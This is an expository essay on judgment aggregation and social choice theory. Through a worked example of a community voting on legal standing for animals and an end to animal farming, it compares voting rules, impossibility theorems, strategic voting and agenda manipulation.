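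The rule also gives absurd results. Two of the charter's three voters accept A, two accept "A if and only if B", and one accepts B, so only B passes. If voter 2 also accepted B, it would fail. Dokow and Holzman proved that, on agendas that are totally blocked but not even-number-negatable, the only rules that satisfy independence and unanimity preservation are those that apply this rule to a fixed, odd-sized set of voters. Monotonicity excludes all of these except dictatorships, where the set contains one voter.

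The original charter agenda, with A, B and "if A then B", avoids dictatorship for a different reason. It is non-simple and even-number-negatable, so a rule that treats all its propositions alike must be a dictatorship. But it is not totally blocked, so some other rules satisfy independence and unanimity preservation. These are oligarchies, in which a fixed group of voters shares all the power. If the group includes everyone, the oligarchy is the quota rule that Dietrich found for material conditionals, under which A needs every vote and B needs only one.

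For the charter's three voters, the result is B without A. Nobody voted for that package, and all three put it last in the rankings that produced the majority cycle.

Avoiding dictatorship therefore does not ensure that power is widely shared. Dokow and Holzman note that, for some agendas that are not totally blocked, a non-dictatorial rule may have to give all the power to just two people. They also observe that an agenda always allows a non-dictatorial rule if it has two unrestricted propositions and a third whose truth depends only on those two, as in the contract case with a fixed legal rule. They suggest that this may explain why List and Pettit needed stronger conditions to turn the paradox into an impossibility theorem.

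Voting on more connections between propositions can rule out the non-dictatorial rules that would otherwise stay consistent. The extended charter is totally blocked and even-number-negatable, so the only consistent rules that satisfy independence and unanimity preservation are dictatorships. Mongin shows that the same is true for the court if its judges vote on the legal rule as well as on the contract, the breach and liability.

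This result for the extended charter depends on the material reading of "if". On the subjunctive reading, rejecting a conditional implies nothing about A or B, so no chain leads from that rejection to anything else, and the extended agenda is not totally blocked.

### Decisions that their criteria fully determine

A moral vision may include a decision that follows entirely from a list of criteria. For example, a community might agree to ban a practice exactly when it causes suffering and is either unnecessary or easy to replace. The community could then vote on each criterion and on the ban, and hope the results are consistent.

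*Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) studies rules that satisfy independence and monotonicity and can produce every possible judgment set. Suppose the criteria are logically independent and all of them matter to a single decision. A rule of this kind other than a dictatorship exists only if exactly one combination of answers to the criteria makes the decision yes, or exactly one makes it no. Even then, every such rule is an oligarchy.

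If the decision requires every criterion to hold, only one combination of answers to the criteria gives a yes, and the community can stay consistent by accepting a proposition only when everyone votes for it. If any one criterion is enough, only one combination gives a no, and the community can accept every proposition that gets at least one vote. But the ban on harmful practices has three combinations that give a yes and five that give a no, so only a dictatorship works.

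Decisions that each allow a consistent rule other than dictatorship can rule out all such rules when combined. For an oligarchy to stay consistent on "if A then B", B must be easy to pass and hard to reject. "If B then C" requires B to be hard to pass and easy to reject. If both conditionals are on the ballot along with A, B and C, these requirements conflict and only dictatorships remain.

Consistency is even harder to maintain when the criteria are connected. In one of Nehring and Puppe's examples, a university department scores a job candidate from 1 to 10 for research and for teaching, and hires anyone whose scores add up to at least 10. Some members give 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the others give 6 and 4. Everyone agrees that the candidate should be hired. But if the department credits her only with the points that everyone grants, she gets 4 for each, and her total of 8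 is too low.

Consistency is easier to achieve when the criteria leave some discretion. *Justifiable Group Choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2009) describes a journal editor who consults three referees. An incorrect paper must be rejected and a correct, original one must be published, but referees may disagree about whether to publish a paper that is correct but unoriginal. The editor can keep the decisions consistent by using majority voting on publication and correctness and requiring unanimity to call the paper original.

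The results are always consistent. A referee who favours publication must think the paper correct, so a majority for publication implies a majority for correctness. If all the referees think the paper original, everyone who thinks it correct must favour publication. The drawback is that any referee can block a finding of originality.

Nehring and Puppe also worked out when a group can use majority voting on the decision without giving anyone a veto on the criteria. The criteria may sometimes force a yes or sometimes a no, but not both. Each criterion must also always count for the decision or always count against it. With enough voters, these requirements are sufficient as well as necessary.

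The charter meets these conditions on the subjunctive reading if we treat B as the decision and A and "if A then B" as the criteria. Accepting both criteria forces B, but no combination of answers on the criteria rules B out. Five voters could require four votes for A, four for the conditional and three for B, which meets Dietrich's condition on thresholds and lets no single voter block any of the three propositions. With only three voters, deciding B by majority would require unanimity on A or on the conditional.

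### Arrow's theorem

Under Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for ranking three or more options can turn every possible list of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how voters rank those two. No voter may be a dictator.

If preferences are treated as judgments of the form "x is better than y", the resemblance to the judgment theorems is exact for rankings without ties. Arrow's condition on pairs becomes independence, and his condition on unanimous preferences becomes unanimity preservation. The remaining step is to check whether the agenda is rich enough.

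With three options, chains of entailment connect every preference to every other, even to its opposite. For example, "x is better than y" entails "x is better than z" if we also assume "y is better than z". Then "x is better than z" entails "y is better than z" if we assume "y is better than x", and "y is better than z" entails "y is better than x" if we assume "z is better than x". The agenda is also even-number-negatable, because the inconsistent cycle "x is better than y, y is better than z, z is better than x" becomes consistent if we reverse its first two preferences, which gives the ranking z, y, x.

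Dokow and Holzman's theorem therefore implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. Arrow's original version also allows voters and the group to be indifferent between options, and deriving it from judgment aggregation requires more formal tools. Mongin admits that social choice theorists may find the available derivations disappointingly indirect.

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem does not imply Arrow's theorem, even without ties. It assumes anonymity, which is a much stronger condition than having no dictator. For example, a rule that gives one of four voters two votes violates anonymity but doesn't make her a dictator. The 2002 theorem also assumes neutrality, and the simple logic it uses cannot express the general statement that preferences are transitive.

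List and Pettit later adapted their argument to rankings without ties, proving that no rule can both treat all voters alike and apply the same method to every pair of options. The proof does not assume that the rule respects unanimity, so it excludes even rules that can override a unanimous preference. Arrow's theorem does not imply their 2002 result, because a judgment set shows a voter's favourite package but not how she ranks the others.

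Arrow's theorem applies directly to a community ranking its four charter packages by comparing them two at a time. If voters may hold any ranking, every rule that respects unanimous preferences and judges each pair separately either fails to produce a ranking for some votes or makes one voter a dictator. These comparisons rule out even an oligarchy, which the votes on A, B and "if A then B" allow.

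## Rules that consider several components together, and what they cost

A community that wants consistent results without handing power to a dictator or a few veto-holders can give up independence. Its decision on animal farming may then depend on what voters think about legal standing and about the link between the two.

To compare the available rules, suppose the community has seven voters. Three want both A (legal standing for animals) and B (an end to animal farming), two want A without B, and two want neither. If "if A then B" is read as a material conditional, only the two who want A without B reject it. Majorities therefore accept A and "if A then B", each by 5 to 2, but reject B by 4 to 3.

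These three results contradict each other, so the group must either overrule at least one of the majorities or leave a question undecided. The rules differ in how they do this.

| Rule | A | If A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each proposition | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based, with A and "if A then B" as premises | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based, with B as the conclusion | open | open | no |
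| Sequential priority, "if A then B" last | yes | no | no |
| Sequential priority, A last | no | yes | no |
| Distance-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Supermajority of five votes | yes | yes | open |

### Premises, conclusions and the order of voting

Under a premise-based rule, the group votes only on chosen premises and derives everything else by logic. When the premises are A and "if A then B", both pass, so the group must accept B even though four of its seven members oppose it.

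The main argument for premise-based voting is that a group should be able to give reasons for what it does, and that its decisions should follow from reasons it has accepted together. Another argument, based on accuracy, comes from earlier work reported in Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). If the questions have right answers, and voters judge each premise independently and better than chance, premise-based voting is, under certain assumptions, more likely to get the conclusion right than a direct vote on it.

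If the group rejected A, however, the rule would leave B undecided, since farming might still end for reasons unrelated to legal standing. List explains that a premise-based rule guarantees a complete result if the premises form a basis, meaning that they are logically independent and their answers settle every other question on the agenda. The premises used here, A and "if A then B", do not form a basis. The group could instead use A and B, which do, but it would then adopt A without B, so whoever picks the premises has a lot of power.

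Under a conclusion-based rule, the group instead votes only on B, rejects it by 4 to 3, and takes no position on A or the conditional. Dietrich and List connect this to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people decide what to do without giving their reasons. This may suit a court, which has to announce a verdict, but it suits the charter less well, because the community has to decide legal standing as a question in its own right and not only as a possible reason for ending farming.

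Sequential priority is a more general method. The group orders the propositions and decides them one at a time, following the majority on each unless earlier decisions already settle it. With our seven voters, any two of the three majority judgments are compatible, so the outcome depends only on which proposition comes last.

| Last in the order | Already accepted | Package adopted |
|---|---|---|
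| B | A, "if A then B" | both |
| If A then B | A, not-B | A only |
| A | "if A then B", not-B | neither |

Sequential priority closes the gap in the premise-based rule, because a group that rejects A goes on to vote on B. But the chair can choose the order of votes to get any of the three packages that have supporters. List notes that people may see this dependence on order as a virtue when some propositions do come first, as constitutional provisions come before ordinary laws. The members of our community don't agree on which propositions come first. The abolitionists would start with A and the conditional, and the defenders of farming would start with B.

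### Overruling the narrowest majority

A distance-based rule selects the consistent judgment set that has the fewest total disagreements with the voters, without ranking the propositions. Each proposition on which a voter's answer differs from the set's counts as one disagreement. The counts for the seven voters are as follows.

| Package | Disagreements on A | On "if A then B" | On B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
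| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A only | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| B only | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The community adopts "Both" because it has the lowest total. Following the majority on every question would produce only seven disagreements, but no consistent package does that. Overruling a majority adds its winning margin to the total. That margin is one vote for the majority against B and three votes for each of the others, so overruling the majority against B adds the fewest disagreements.

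This is a reasonable way to stay close to majority rule, and researchers have reached it by several routes. According to *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015), it has been called the median rule, the prototype rule, the maximum weighted agenda rule and the simple scoring rule. A similar rule, the ranked agenda rule, works like sequential priority but takes the propositions in order of support, from most votes to fewest. On our seven ballots it also leads to "both", because A and the conditional have five votes each and not-B has only four.

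The two rules can give different results on longer agendas because the distance-based rule may overrule one large majority to uphold several smaller ones, while the ranked agenda rule upholds the largest majorities first.

Counting disagreements treats every proposition as equally important. Losing on whether farming should end adds one disagreement to a voter's count, and so does losing on the wording of a conditional. A farmer might reasonably object that the first loss should count for more, since ending farming would put her out of business.

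The distance-based rule can also be hard to compute. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, proved that computers can quickly compute the results of quota rules and of a standard premise-based rule. They also proved that computing the result of the distance-based rule is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. As with the search for a Condorcet winner, this matters mainly for long ballots. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* notes that good practical methods exist for many logical problems that are hard in the worst case.

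### Leaving a question open

The community could instead require a supermajority to accept any proposition or its negation. If the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees that the group never contradicts itself.

Counting rejections explains this, just as it explains why three simple majorities can clash. Above this threshold, fewer than 1/k of the voters reject each given accepted proposition, so at least one voter accepts all of any k accepted propositions. Because each voter is consistent, those k propositions must be consistent too.

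For the charter, k is 3 because of the set {A, if A then B, not-B}. A proposition therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least five of the seven. A and "if A then B" both have enough votes. B has three and not-B has four, so the group accepts neither.

The result is consistent but awkward. The community officially believes that animals should have standing, and that if they should have it, farming should end, yet it declines to conclude that farming should end. Since a charter that doesn't address farming leaves it as it is, the three abolitionists will feel that they lost the vote even though the community accepted their argument.

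A rule could require the group to accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted, while still letting it leave other questions open. List reports that this small addition brings back oligarchy on richly connected agendas if the rule also satisfies independence and preserves unanimity. The group can then accept only what every member of some fixed set of voters accepts.

High thresholds also cause deadlock. With nine propositions in a minimally inconsistent set, the group would need almost 90 per cent support to decide anything. List suggests that such thresholds might suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the EU Council of Ministers. They are unlikely to work well for a community that turned to voting because it could not reach consensus.

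### Disagreement along a single line

All these rules must work for any combination of ballots, but a community whose members disagree in an orderly way can keep ordinary majority voting.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) defines a condition called unidimensional alignment. It holds if the voters can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The dividing point can differ between propositions.

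When the number of voters is odd, one person stands in the middle of the line. If she accepts a proposition, so does everyone on at least one side of her. Together they make up more than half the voters, so the proposition passes. If she rejects it, a majority rejects it for the same reason. The majority therefore agrees with her on every question, and since her judgments are consistent, so are the group's. When the number of voters is even, the group accepts whatever the two middle voters both accept, and it leaves a question open only when the vote is tied.

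The seven voters cannot form such a line, because if they could, their majority judgments would not have been inconsistent. But suppose the two who want neither A nor B also reject "if A then B", as the subjunctive reading allows. The voters can then line up with the three who want both first, the two who want only A next, and the two who want neither last. The fourth voter, in the middle, wants only A, and majorities now accept A and reject both the conditional and B, as that voter does.

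List interprets alignment as agreement among voters about what they disagree on. For example, voters may be spread along a scale from liberal to conservative, with each proposition having its own point where support changes to opposition. This condition orders the voters, unlike the single-switch condition for independent components, which orders the components. List also allows a different ordering of voters for each topic, provided the topics are logically unconnected.

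Alignment guarantees consistent majority judgments, but so does a looser condition, value restriction. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no voter accepts together. On the charter agenda, this holds whenever at least one of the positions "both", "A only" and "neither" has no supporters.

Some theorists of democracy hope that discussion can create this kind of structure without creating agreement. It may, and List treats whether it does as an empirical question whose answer will differ between groups. A community can encourage discussion, but it can't make alignment a rule, because that would mean excluding any voter whose honest opinions break the alignment.

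### What voters gain by misreporting their judgments

Under the premise-based rule, the seven voters adopt "both". The two who want A only can prevent this by pretending to want neither. A then gets three votes out of seven and fails. The group still accepts "if A then B", but without A, B no longer follows, so farming continues.

The two voters have given up legal standing, which they sincerely wanted. But if they would rather have no charter than lose farming, like voter 2 in the three-voter community, lying leaves them better off. Both must lie for this to work, because if only one did, A would still pass by 4 to 3. In the three-voter community, voter 2 could do it alone.

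Voters can manipulate the distance-based rule in the same way. If the two voters claim to want neither, "neither" wins with six disagreements, while "both" still has eight. If only one of them lies, the two packages tie at eight.

Dietrich and List proved that, under universal domain, only independent and monotonic rules are non-manipulable, or safe from such lies by any single voter, so a rule that gives up independence is open to them.

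Under an independent rule, a voter can affect the result on B only through her answer on B. If the rule is also monotonic, a false answer there never helps her. But if her answer on A can change the result on B, then for some combination of votes she gains by lying about A.

Conclusion-based voting and uniform supermajority voting meet both conditions by leaving questions undecided, so they are safe from this sort of manipulation.

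A voter who can manipulate the result may have no motive to do so. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want an official panel to agree, because higher taxes would follow. Someone else might care mainly that the group reasons well. If all voters are "reason-oriented" in this sense, caring only about the group's answers on the premises, premise-based voting gives them no incentive to lie.

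If voters are "outcome-oriented" and care only about the conclusion, premise-based voting gives the same result as conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List use the example of a university committee that grants tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. A member who opposes tenure does best to vote no on both, whatever she thinks of the candidate's work. Supporters vote yes on both. Each premise then receives the same votes that tenure would have received in a direct vote.

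Charter voters fit neither description neatly, because A is both a reason and a policy. The two who want only A care about standing for its own sake, which gives them some incentive to be honest. The strength of that incentive depends on how much they want to keep farming.

Endriss and colleagues also found that deciding whether a voter can successfully manipulate a premise-based rule is NP-complete. That offers some protection on very large agendas, but not on the charter agenda, where anyone can see within a minute which false vote would help them. Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on this protection, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in practice.

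### Answers that come in degrees

Many parts of a moral vision are matters of degree. A charter might have to set the number of farms that must close, the compensation for each and the total budget. Averaging people's answers does not necessarily avoid the contradictions that arise from forcing them to say yes or no.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that taking the median or average of each quantity separately can produce inconsistent results. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two. Their median estimates of output per worker and the number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but their median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. With averages, the implied GDP is 3,090 billion and the average estimate is about 3,016 billion.

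They prove an impossibility theorem for all such problems, whether the answers are yes or no, grades or numbers. When there is a minimally inconsistent set of answers to three or more questions, no rule can treat voters equally, treat any two competing judgment sets equally, decide each question separately, always give consistent results for consistent voters, and keep its result when another voter comes to agree with it. A non-manipulable rule must decide each question separately and meet the last condition, so no non-manipulable rule can meet the other three.

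Of the rules they compare, only dictatorships, distance-based rules and the global plurality rule are consistent in general. The global plurality rule adopts the complete judgment set that the most voters submit. For our seven voters the result is "both", which three of them submitted, but the rule doesn't take into account how similar the other ballots are. On a long agenda where no two people agree about everything, every submitted judgment set would tie with one vote.

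Dietrich and List are fairly favourable to taking the median answer on each question, which for yes-or-no questions is majority voting. (This differs from the distance-based rule that others have called the median rule.) Taking the average rewards exaggeration, because anyone who finds the result too low can raise it by reporting a higher figure than she believes, whereas doing this doesn't change the median.

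The median answers to different questions can be inconsistent with each other, but this happens less often if voters are competent. Suppose that on every question, each voter independently has a better-than-even chance of not guessing too high, and also of not guessing too low. As the group grows, the chance that the median is exactly right on every question approaches certainty. Since the true answers are consistent with each other, the chance that the medians are consistent approaches certainty too.

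This is consistent with List's finding that large groups of fairly competent voters can contradict themselves, because in his example most voters were wrong about the conditional. The new theorem requires competence on the compound questions as well, and Dietrich and List themselves call its assumptions very unrealistic.

Probabilities are an exception. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) describes a rule that makes the group's probability for each proposition a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The results are always coherent, and nobody has to be a dictator. If our seven voters are all certain of their views and have equal weight, the group gives A a probability of 5/7, "if A then B" 5/7 and B 3/7. These figures are consistent because they match a 3/7 chance that "both" is right, 2/7 for "A only" and 2/7 for "neither".

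But the community must eventually either close the farms or leave them open. If it accepts every proposition with a probability above one half, its judgments can again be inconsistent. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) extends the distance-based rule to avoid this. The group chooses the consistent set of yes-or-no answers closest to the probabilities its members stated. Their confidence then influences the decision, but when majority judgments conflict, the group must still overrule at least one of them.

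### Bonus votes

Someone can be equally confident that fur farming and circuses with animals are wrong, but care far more about one of them. Separate yes-or-no votes don't record this difference in intensity, so three voters could pass three bans even though all three would have preferred to pass none.

Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, proposed giving voters one ordinary vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to add to whichever proposal they choose. Storable votes use the same idea, giving people a stock of votes to distribute over a series of decisions. In laboratory experiments by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, people cast more votes on the decisions they cared about more.

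For example, each of the three voters with the bans wanted two of them, but cared three times as much about keeping the third practice as about getting either ban. Suppose each adds a bonus vote, worth two ordinary votes, to defend that practice. Every ban then has two votes for it and three against, so all three fail, and everyone prefers this package to the original result.

Now suppose each voter cares only slightly more about the practice she wants to keep, with weights of 1.1, 1 and 1. If the voters cast their bonus votes in the same way, all three bans fail again, but each voter gets 1.1 instead of the 2 that all three bans would have given her. A bonus vote worth half an ordinary vote would have let all three bans pass in both cases, which is right in this case and wrong in the first. The two cases produce the same ballots because a ballot shows which practice a voter cares about most,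 but not how much more she cares about it.

Similarly, in Casella and Gelman's model, with many voters and unrelated proposals, some positive value for the bonus vote always raises voters' expected satisfaction compared with majority voting, but in the basic model too high a value can lower it. The gain is modest. If the intensities of voters' preferences are spread evenly from zero to a maximum, the bonus vote increases majority voting's advantage over tossing a coin by about 6 per cent with three proposals and about 1 per cent with fifty.

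Several bonus votes of different sizes do better, raising the advantage by 8 per cent with three proposals and by up to 15 per cent with many. In all these cases supporters and opponents care equally on average, and the absolute gain per person shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The gain can remain in a very large electorate if voters are evenly split but one side tends to care more, which is the situation most people have in mind when they worry about intense minorities.

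Casella and Gelman say that their case for bonus votes can be made without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. They imagine voters choosing the rule before they know which proposals will come up or how they will feel about them, so each voter weighs her own possible futures. That is plausible for a permanent referendum system, but less so for a community that already contains a livestock farmer and an abolitionist who both know exactly where they will place their bonus votes. Since everyone gets the same bonus, a person with a great deal at stake on every question also has no more influence than someone mildly interested in all of them.

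Bonus votes also don't help when components depend on each other. Casella and Gelman acknowledge that if a voter's wishes on one proposal depend on the result of another, the group is choosing among all the packages, and the familiar paradoxes can return. Voter 1, who wants farming to end only if animals get legal standing, would not know which way to cast her bonus vote on B.

### Adding up utilities, and bargaining

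The most thorough remedy is to have voters score each complete package by how much they value it, then choose the package with the highest total score. Suppose the seven voters give these scores.

| | Both | A only | Neither | B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who want both | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Each of the two who want A only | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the two who want neither | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
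| Total for all seven | 40 | 42 | 45 | 0 |

The voters' rankings produce a majority cycle. "Both" beats "A only" by 5 to 2, "A only" beats "neither" by 5 to 2, and "neither" beats "both" by 4 to 3. The totals cannot form a cycle because they are numbers on a single scale, and "neither" comes first with 45.

Adding up scores also prevents the group from choosing a package that everyone likes less than another, since the other would have a higher total. Voters don't need separable preferences, since they score whole packages. The result is always consistent because every package is consistent. The distance-based rule also adds up scores, assuming that each voter loses exactly one unit for every proposition on which she disagrees with the result.

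The difficulty is comparing one voter's scores with another's. Suppose the three who want both care twice as much about the whole matter as everyone else. Doubling their scores gives totals of 70 for "both", 60 for "A only" and 54 for "neither", so the winner changes even though nobody's ranking has. Putting every voter on a scale from 0 to 10 only hides the comparison, because it assumes that the gap between the best and worst packages matters equally to everyone. A weighted sum makes the assumption explicit by multiplying each person's scores by a weight, but somebody has to choose the weights.

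Voters can also exaggerate. If the three who want both report 0 for every other package, the totals become 40 for "both", 24 for "A only" and 36 for "neither", so "both" wins. A charter with ten components would require 1,024 scores from each voter, unless preferences are simple enough that these can be calculated from scores for the separate components.

People may also object to this method on moral grounds. Adding up voters' satisfaction makes sense for dividing a budget, but less sense when the vote is meant to express a judgment about what animals are owed, because caring intensely about a claim does not make it more likely to be true.

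Bargaining theory offers a way to use intensities without comparing them between people. In the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the group picks the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Doubling one person's scores doubles every product, so the choice stays the same.

The result of bargaining depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the voters don't agree. If the three voters with unequal weights know that all three bans will take effect unless they agree on something else, then having no bans is the only package they all prefer, and bargaining produces it. But if the seven charter voters fall back on having no charter, the two who want neither already have their favourite outcome, so there will be no charter. Bargaining gives a veto to anyone who is happy with the status quo, which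 on many moral questions is what the other side wants to change.

### Protecting the losing side

Rules based on total votes, disagreements or utilities can all leave the same people losing repeatedly. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study two alternatives based on the number of propositions on which each voter disagrees with the result. A maximin rule minimises the largest of these numbers, and an equity rule minimises the gap between the largest and the smallest.

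Neither rule settles the choice for our seven voters. The maximin rule leaves a three-way tie between "both", "A only" and "neither", because for each of these, the voter who disagrees most does so on two propositions. Under the equity rule all four packages tie, including "B only", which nobody wants. The results don't depend on how many people hold each view, so adding a thousand abolitionists would change nothing. Botan and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both ideals, and that any rule satisfying one of them must sometimes reject a consistent majority judgment and can be manipulated.

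Proportional rules try to give each group influence in line with its size. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) compares ways of combining the values of a majority and a minority into one ranking of options. When the two groups are nearly opposed, the ordinary average of their positions gives the majority's ranking and leaves the minority with almost no influence. Averaging the directions of their positions, measured as angles, guarantees each group at least its proportional share of the pairwise comparisons.

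Links between components limit what such rules can guarantee. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) gives an example with two voters and two proposals, exactly one of which must pass. One voter wants only the first to pass, and the other wants only the second. Each voter is half the group, so each seems entitled to decide one of the two proposals. But whichever proposal passes, one voter gets their way on both and the other on neither.

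Chingoma and colleagues respond by counting a group's complaint only if there is a feasible alternative that all its members would prefer. Even then, they can guarantee full proportionality only for restricted kinds of agenda, with approximate guarantees for a wider class. A minority can get its share only if there are enough decisions to divide and the links between them leave room for compromise. The charter has one decision about standing and one about farming, which leaves very little to divide.

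## Does a better choice of components solve the problem?

So far we have taken the list of components as given. A defender of piecemeal voting could reply that contradictions and cycles only show that the drafters chose badly, and that a better list would avoid them. Her case for dividing up a moral vision needs three premises:

1. People judge the components of a moral vision more reliably than they judge the whole.
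2. The group has a majority view on each component.
3. The majority's answers, put together, are the group's moral vision.

### Are components easier to judge?

The best support for the first premise is the accuracy argument for premise-based voting. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives an example in which each voter has a 65 per cent chance of being right about each of two premises, but only about a 42 per cent chance of accepting both when both are true. A large group of such voters will do better voting on the premises than on the conclusion.

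Sometimes, though, people judge the whole better than the parts. List imagines a space agency's board of experts deciding whether a shuttle is safe. When something is wrong, most of the experts can tell, but they suspect different parts. If 60 per cent sense a fault but split evenly over which of three parts is to blame, only 20 per cent will vote against any one part. A board that votes part by part will then declare a faulty shuttle safe, while a direct vote would ground it.

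The components of a moral question are probably easier to judge than the whole in some cases but not in others. It may be easier to judge whether hens suffer in cages, and whether farmers could do without the cages, than to judge a programme of farm reform. But people can also be much surer that a practice is wrong than about which principle it violates. List advises groups to vote on whichever propositions their members judge competently. That is sensible if the questions have right answers, but an abolitionist and a livestock farmer are unlikely to agree about which questions their neighbours judge well.

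### The same votes, three visions

The second premise is almost trivially true, because with an odd number of voters and no abstentions, every yes-or-no question has a majority answer. But this holds for all yes-or-no questions, not only the ones on the drafters' list.

Suppose someone proposes a new component for the charter, "treat A and B alike", meaning that the community should adopt either both A (legal standing) and B (an end to animal farming) or neither. Voter 1 wants both and voter 3 wants neither, so they vote yes. Voter 2 wants A without B, so she votes no.

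| | A | B | Alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

No package fits all three majority answers. The community can avoid the contradiction by voting on only two of the questions. Any two form a basis, meaning that their answers can never conflict and together settle the third. But the result depends on which two the community picks.

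| Components on the ballot | Majority answers | Package adopted | Whose ideal it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes, no | A only | Voter 2 |
| A and "alike" | yes, yes | both | Voter 1 |
| B and "alike" | no, yes | neither | Voter 3 |

The voters' views are the same in every row, and the two questions in each pair are logically unconnected, as careful drafters would want. Yet whoever picks the pair decides which of the three voters gets their ideal charter. So the third premise fails. The majority's answers form a coherent vision, but a different one for each list of components.

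With three voters, the three bases select three different packages whenever each voter wants a different one. If two voters want the same package, it wins under every basis. With any larger odd number of voters, the three bases either all select the same package or select three different ones. If every voter is equally likely to want each of the four packages, the chance of three different results is 3/8 with three voters and approaches one half as the group grows.

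The two-component charter has only three bases, because only A, B and "alike" split the four packages two and two, and any two of these questions form a basis. A three-component charter has 840 bases, counting a question and its negation as one.

The German parliament faced a similar choice in 1991, when it debated leaving Bonn for Berlin. The motions included moving the parliament, moving the government, and keeping the two in the same city. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, imagine a committee of three in which one member wants to move both, one only the parliament, and one only the government. If the committee votes on the parliament and the government, both move. If it votes on the parliament and on keeping the two together, only the parliament moves. If it votes on the government and on keeping the two together, only the government moves.

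"Treat A and B alike" can be a real component even though we built it out of A and B, because that reflects only the order in which we introduced the questions. Someone who started with A and "alike" could define B from them, since farming should end exactly when the answers to A and "alike" match.

Philosophers of science have had the same argument about how to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. One way is to count the basic statements it gets right, but David Miller objected in 1974 that rewriting theories with different basic statements can change their ranking. Some philosophers replied that nature makes certain properties basic. Cariani and colleagues allow that this may work in metaphysics but see no reason why every group decision should have one privileged formulation. In the Bonn case, all three motions seem equally basic.

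### Can a rule ignore the choice of basis?

If no list of components is privileged, the community might look for a rule that gives the same result whichever list it uses. Cariani and colleagues worked out what such rules look like, assuming that the group must always choose exactly one complete package. When there are at least two more packages than voters, the rule must always choose a package that at least one voter holds.

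To see why, suppose the rule chose a package that nobody submitted. There would then be at least one other package that nobody submitted. We could redescribe the components so that those two packages change places and every ballot stays the same. Identical ballots must produce the same result, but the redescription requires the result to switch to the other package, which is a contradiction.

The same kind of argument shows that the rule can depend only on which voters agree with one another, not on what they believe. If no two voters agree, it must favour somebody because of who she is, so it cannot treat voters equally. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, voters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their judgments. With ten components the theorem covers groups of up to 1,022 people, and with twenty, more than a million. The two-component charter is just too small for the theorem to cover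 its three voters. In that case a rule could also be unaffected by the choice of basis if it adopted the one package that nobody wants.

The group can treat voters equally if it accepts ties. The global plurality rule, which adopts the complete package that the most voters submit, gives the same result under every basis. For the three charter voters, that result is a three-way tie.

Putting A, B and "alike" on the ballot together removes the need to choose two of the three questions, but the distance-based rule, which picks the package with the fewest disagreements with voters, then gives the same result as plurality voting. Any two different packages disagree on exactly two of the three questions, so all rival packages are equally far from a voter's ideal. The rule therefore picks the package with the most first choices.

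An ill-intentioned chair can manipulate the result by choosing the questions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes the chair of a central bank who wants his board to predict inflation, although he knows that most members don't expect it. He takes "prices will rise" off the agenda and replaces it with "the economy will grow" and "if the economy grows, prices will rise". Different majorities accept the two propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. Both are reasonable questions for a central bank, so the members may not notice the manipulation.

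Dietrich proved that on any agenda with more than one question, only a dictatorship or a rule that ignores the votes can fully prevent such tricks. Under any other rule, changing the agenda can alter what the group accepts, either directly or as an implication of its decisions.

He also considered a weaker standard, under which changing the agenda may never reverse an explicit decision or anything on which all voters agree, even by implication. If the group must also adopt any judgment set that every voter submits, still only dictatorships meet this standard, except on agendas with at most two questions or agendas whose propositions each imply the next. "At most ten farms may stay open" and "at most twenty farms may stay open" form a scale of the second kind. Majority voting is safe on such a scale, but few moral visions consist of a single one.

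### Do some components come first as reasons?

Philip Pettit, who named the discursive dilemma, thinks that when a group's majority reasons conflict with its majority verdict, the reasons should prevail. On his view, as Kornhauser and Sager explain it in *The Many as One*, a group may impose something on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that require it and the members had a fair chance to contest those principles. A farmer who must give up her herd can then ask why and get an answer that the community has endorsed.

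List separates two demands in this view. The first is that a group should be able to give reasons for what it does. The second is that its reasons and decisions should be consistent over time and across issues, as we expect of a person. Pettit and the legal theorist Bruce Chapman think that a group reasons together only if it settles the premises first and draws the conclusion from them, so they see nothing wrong with overruling the majority on a conclusion.

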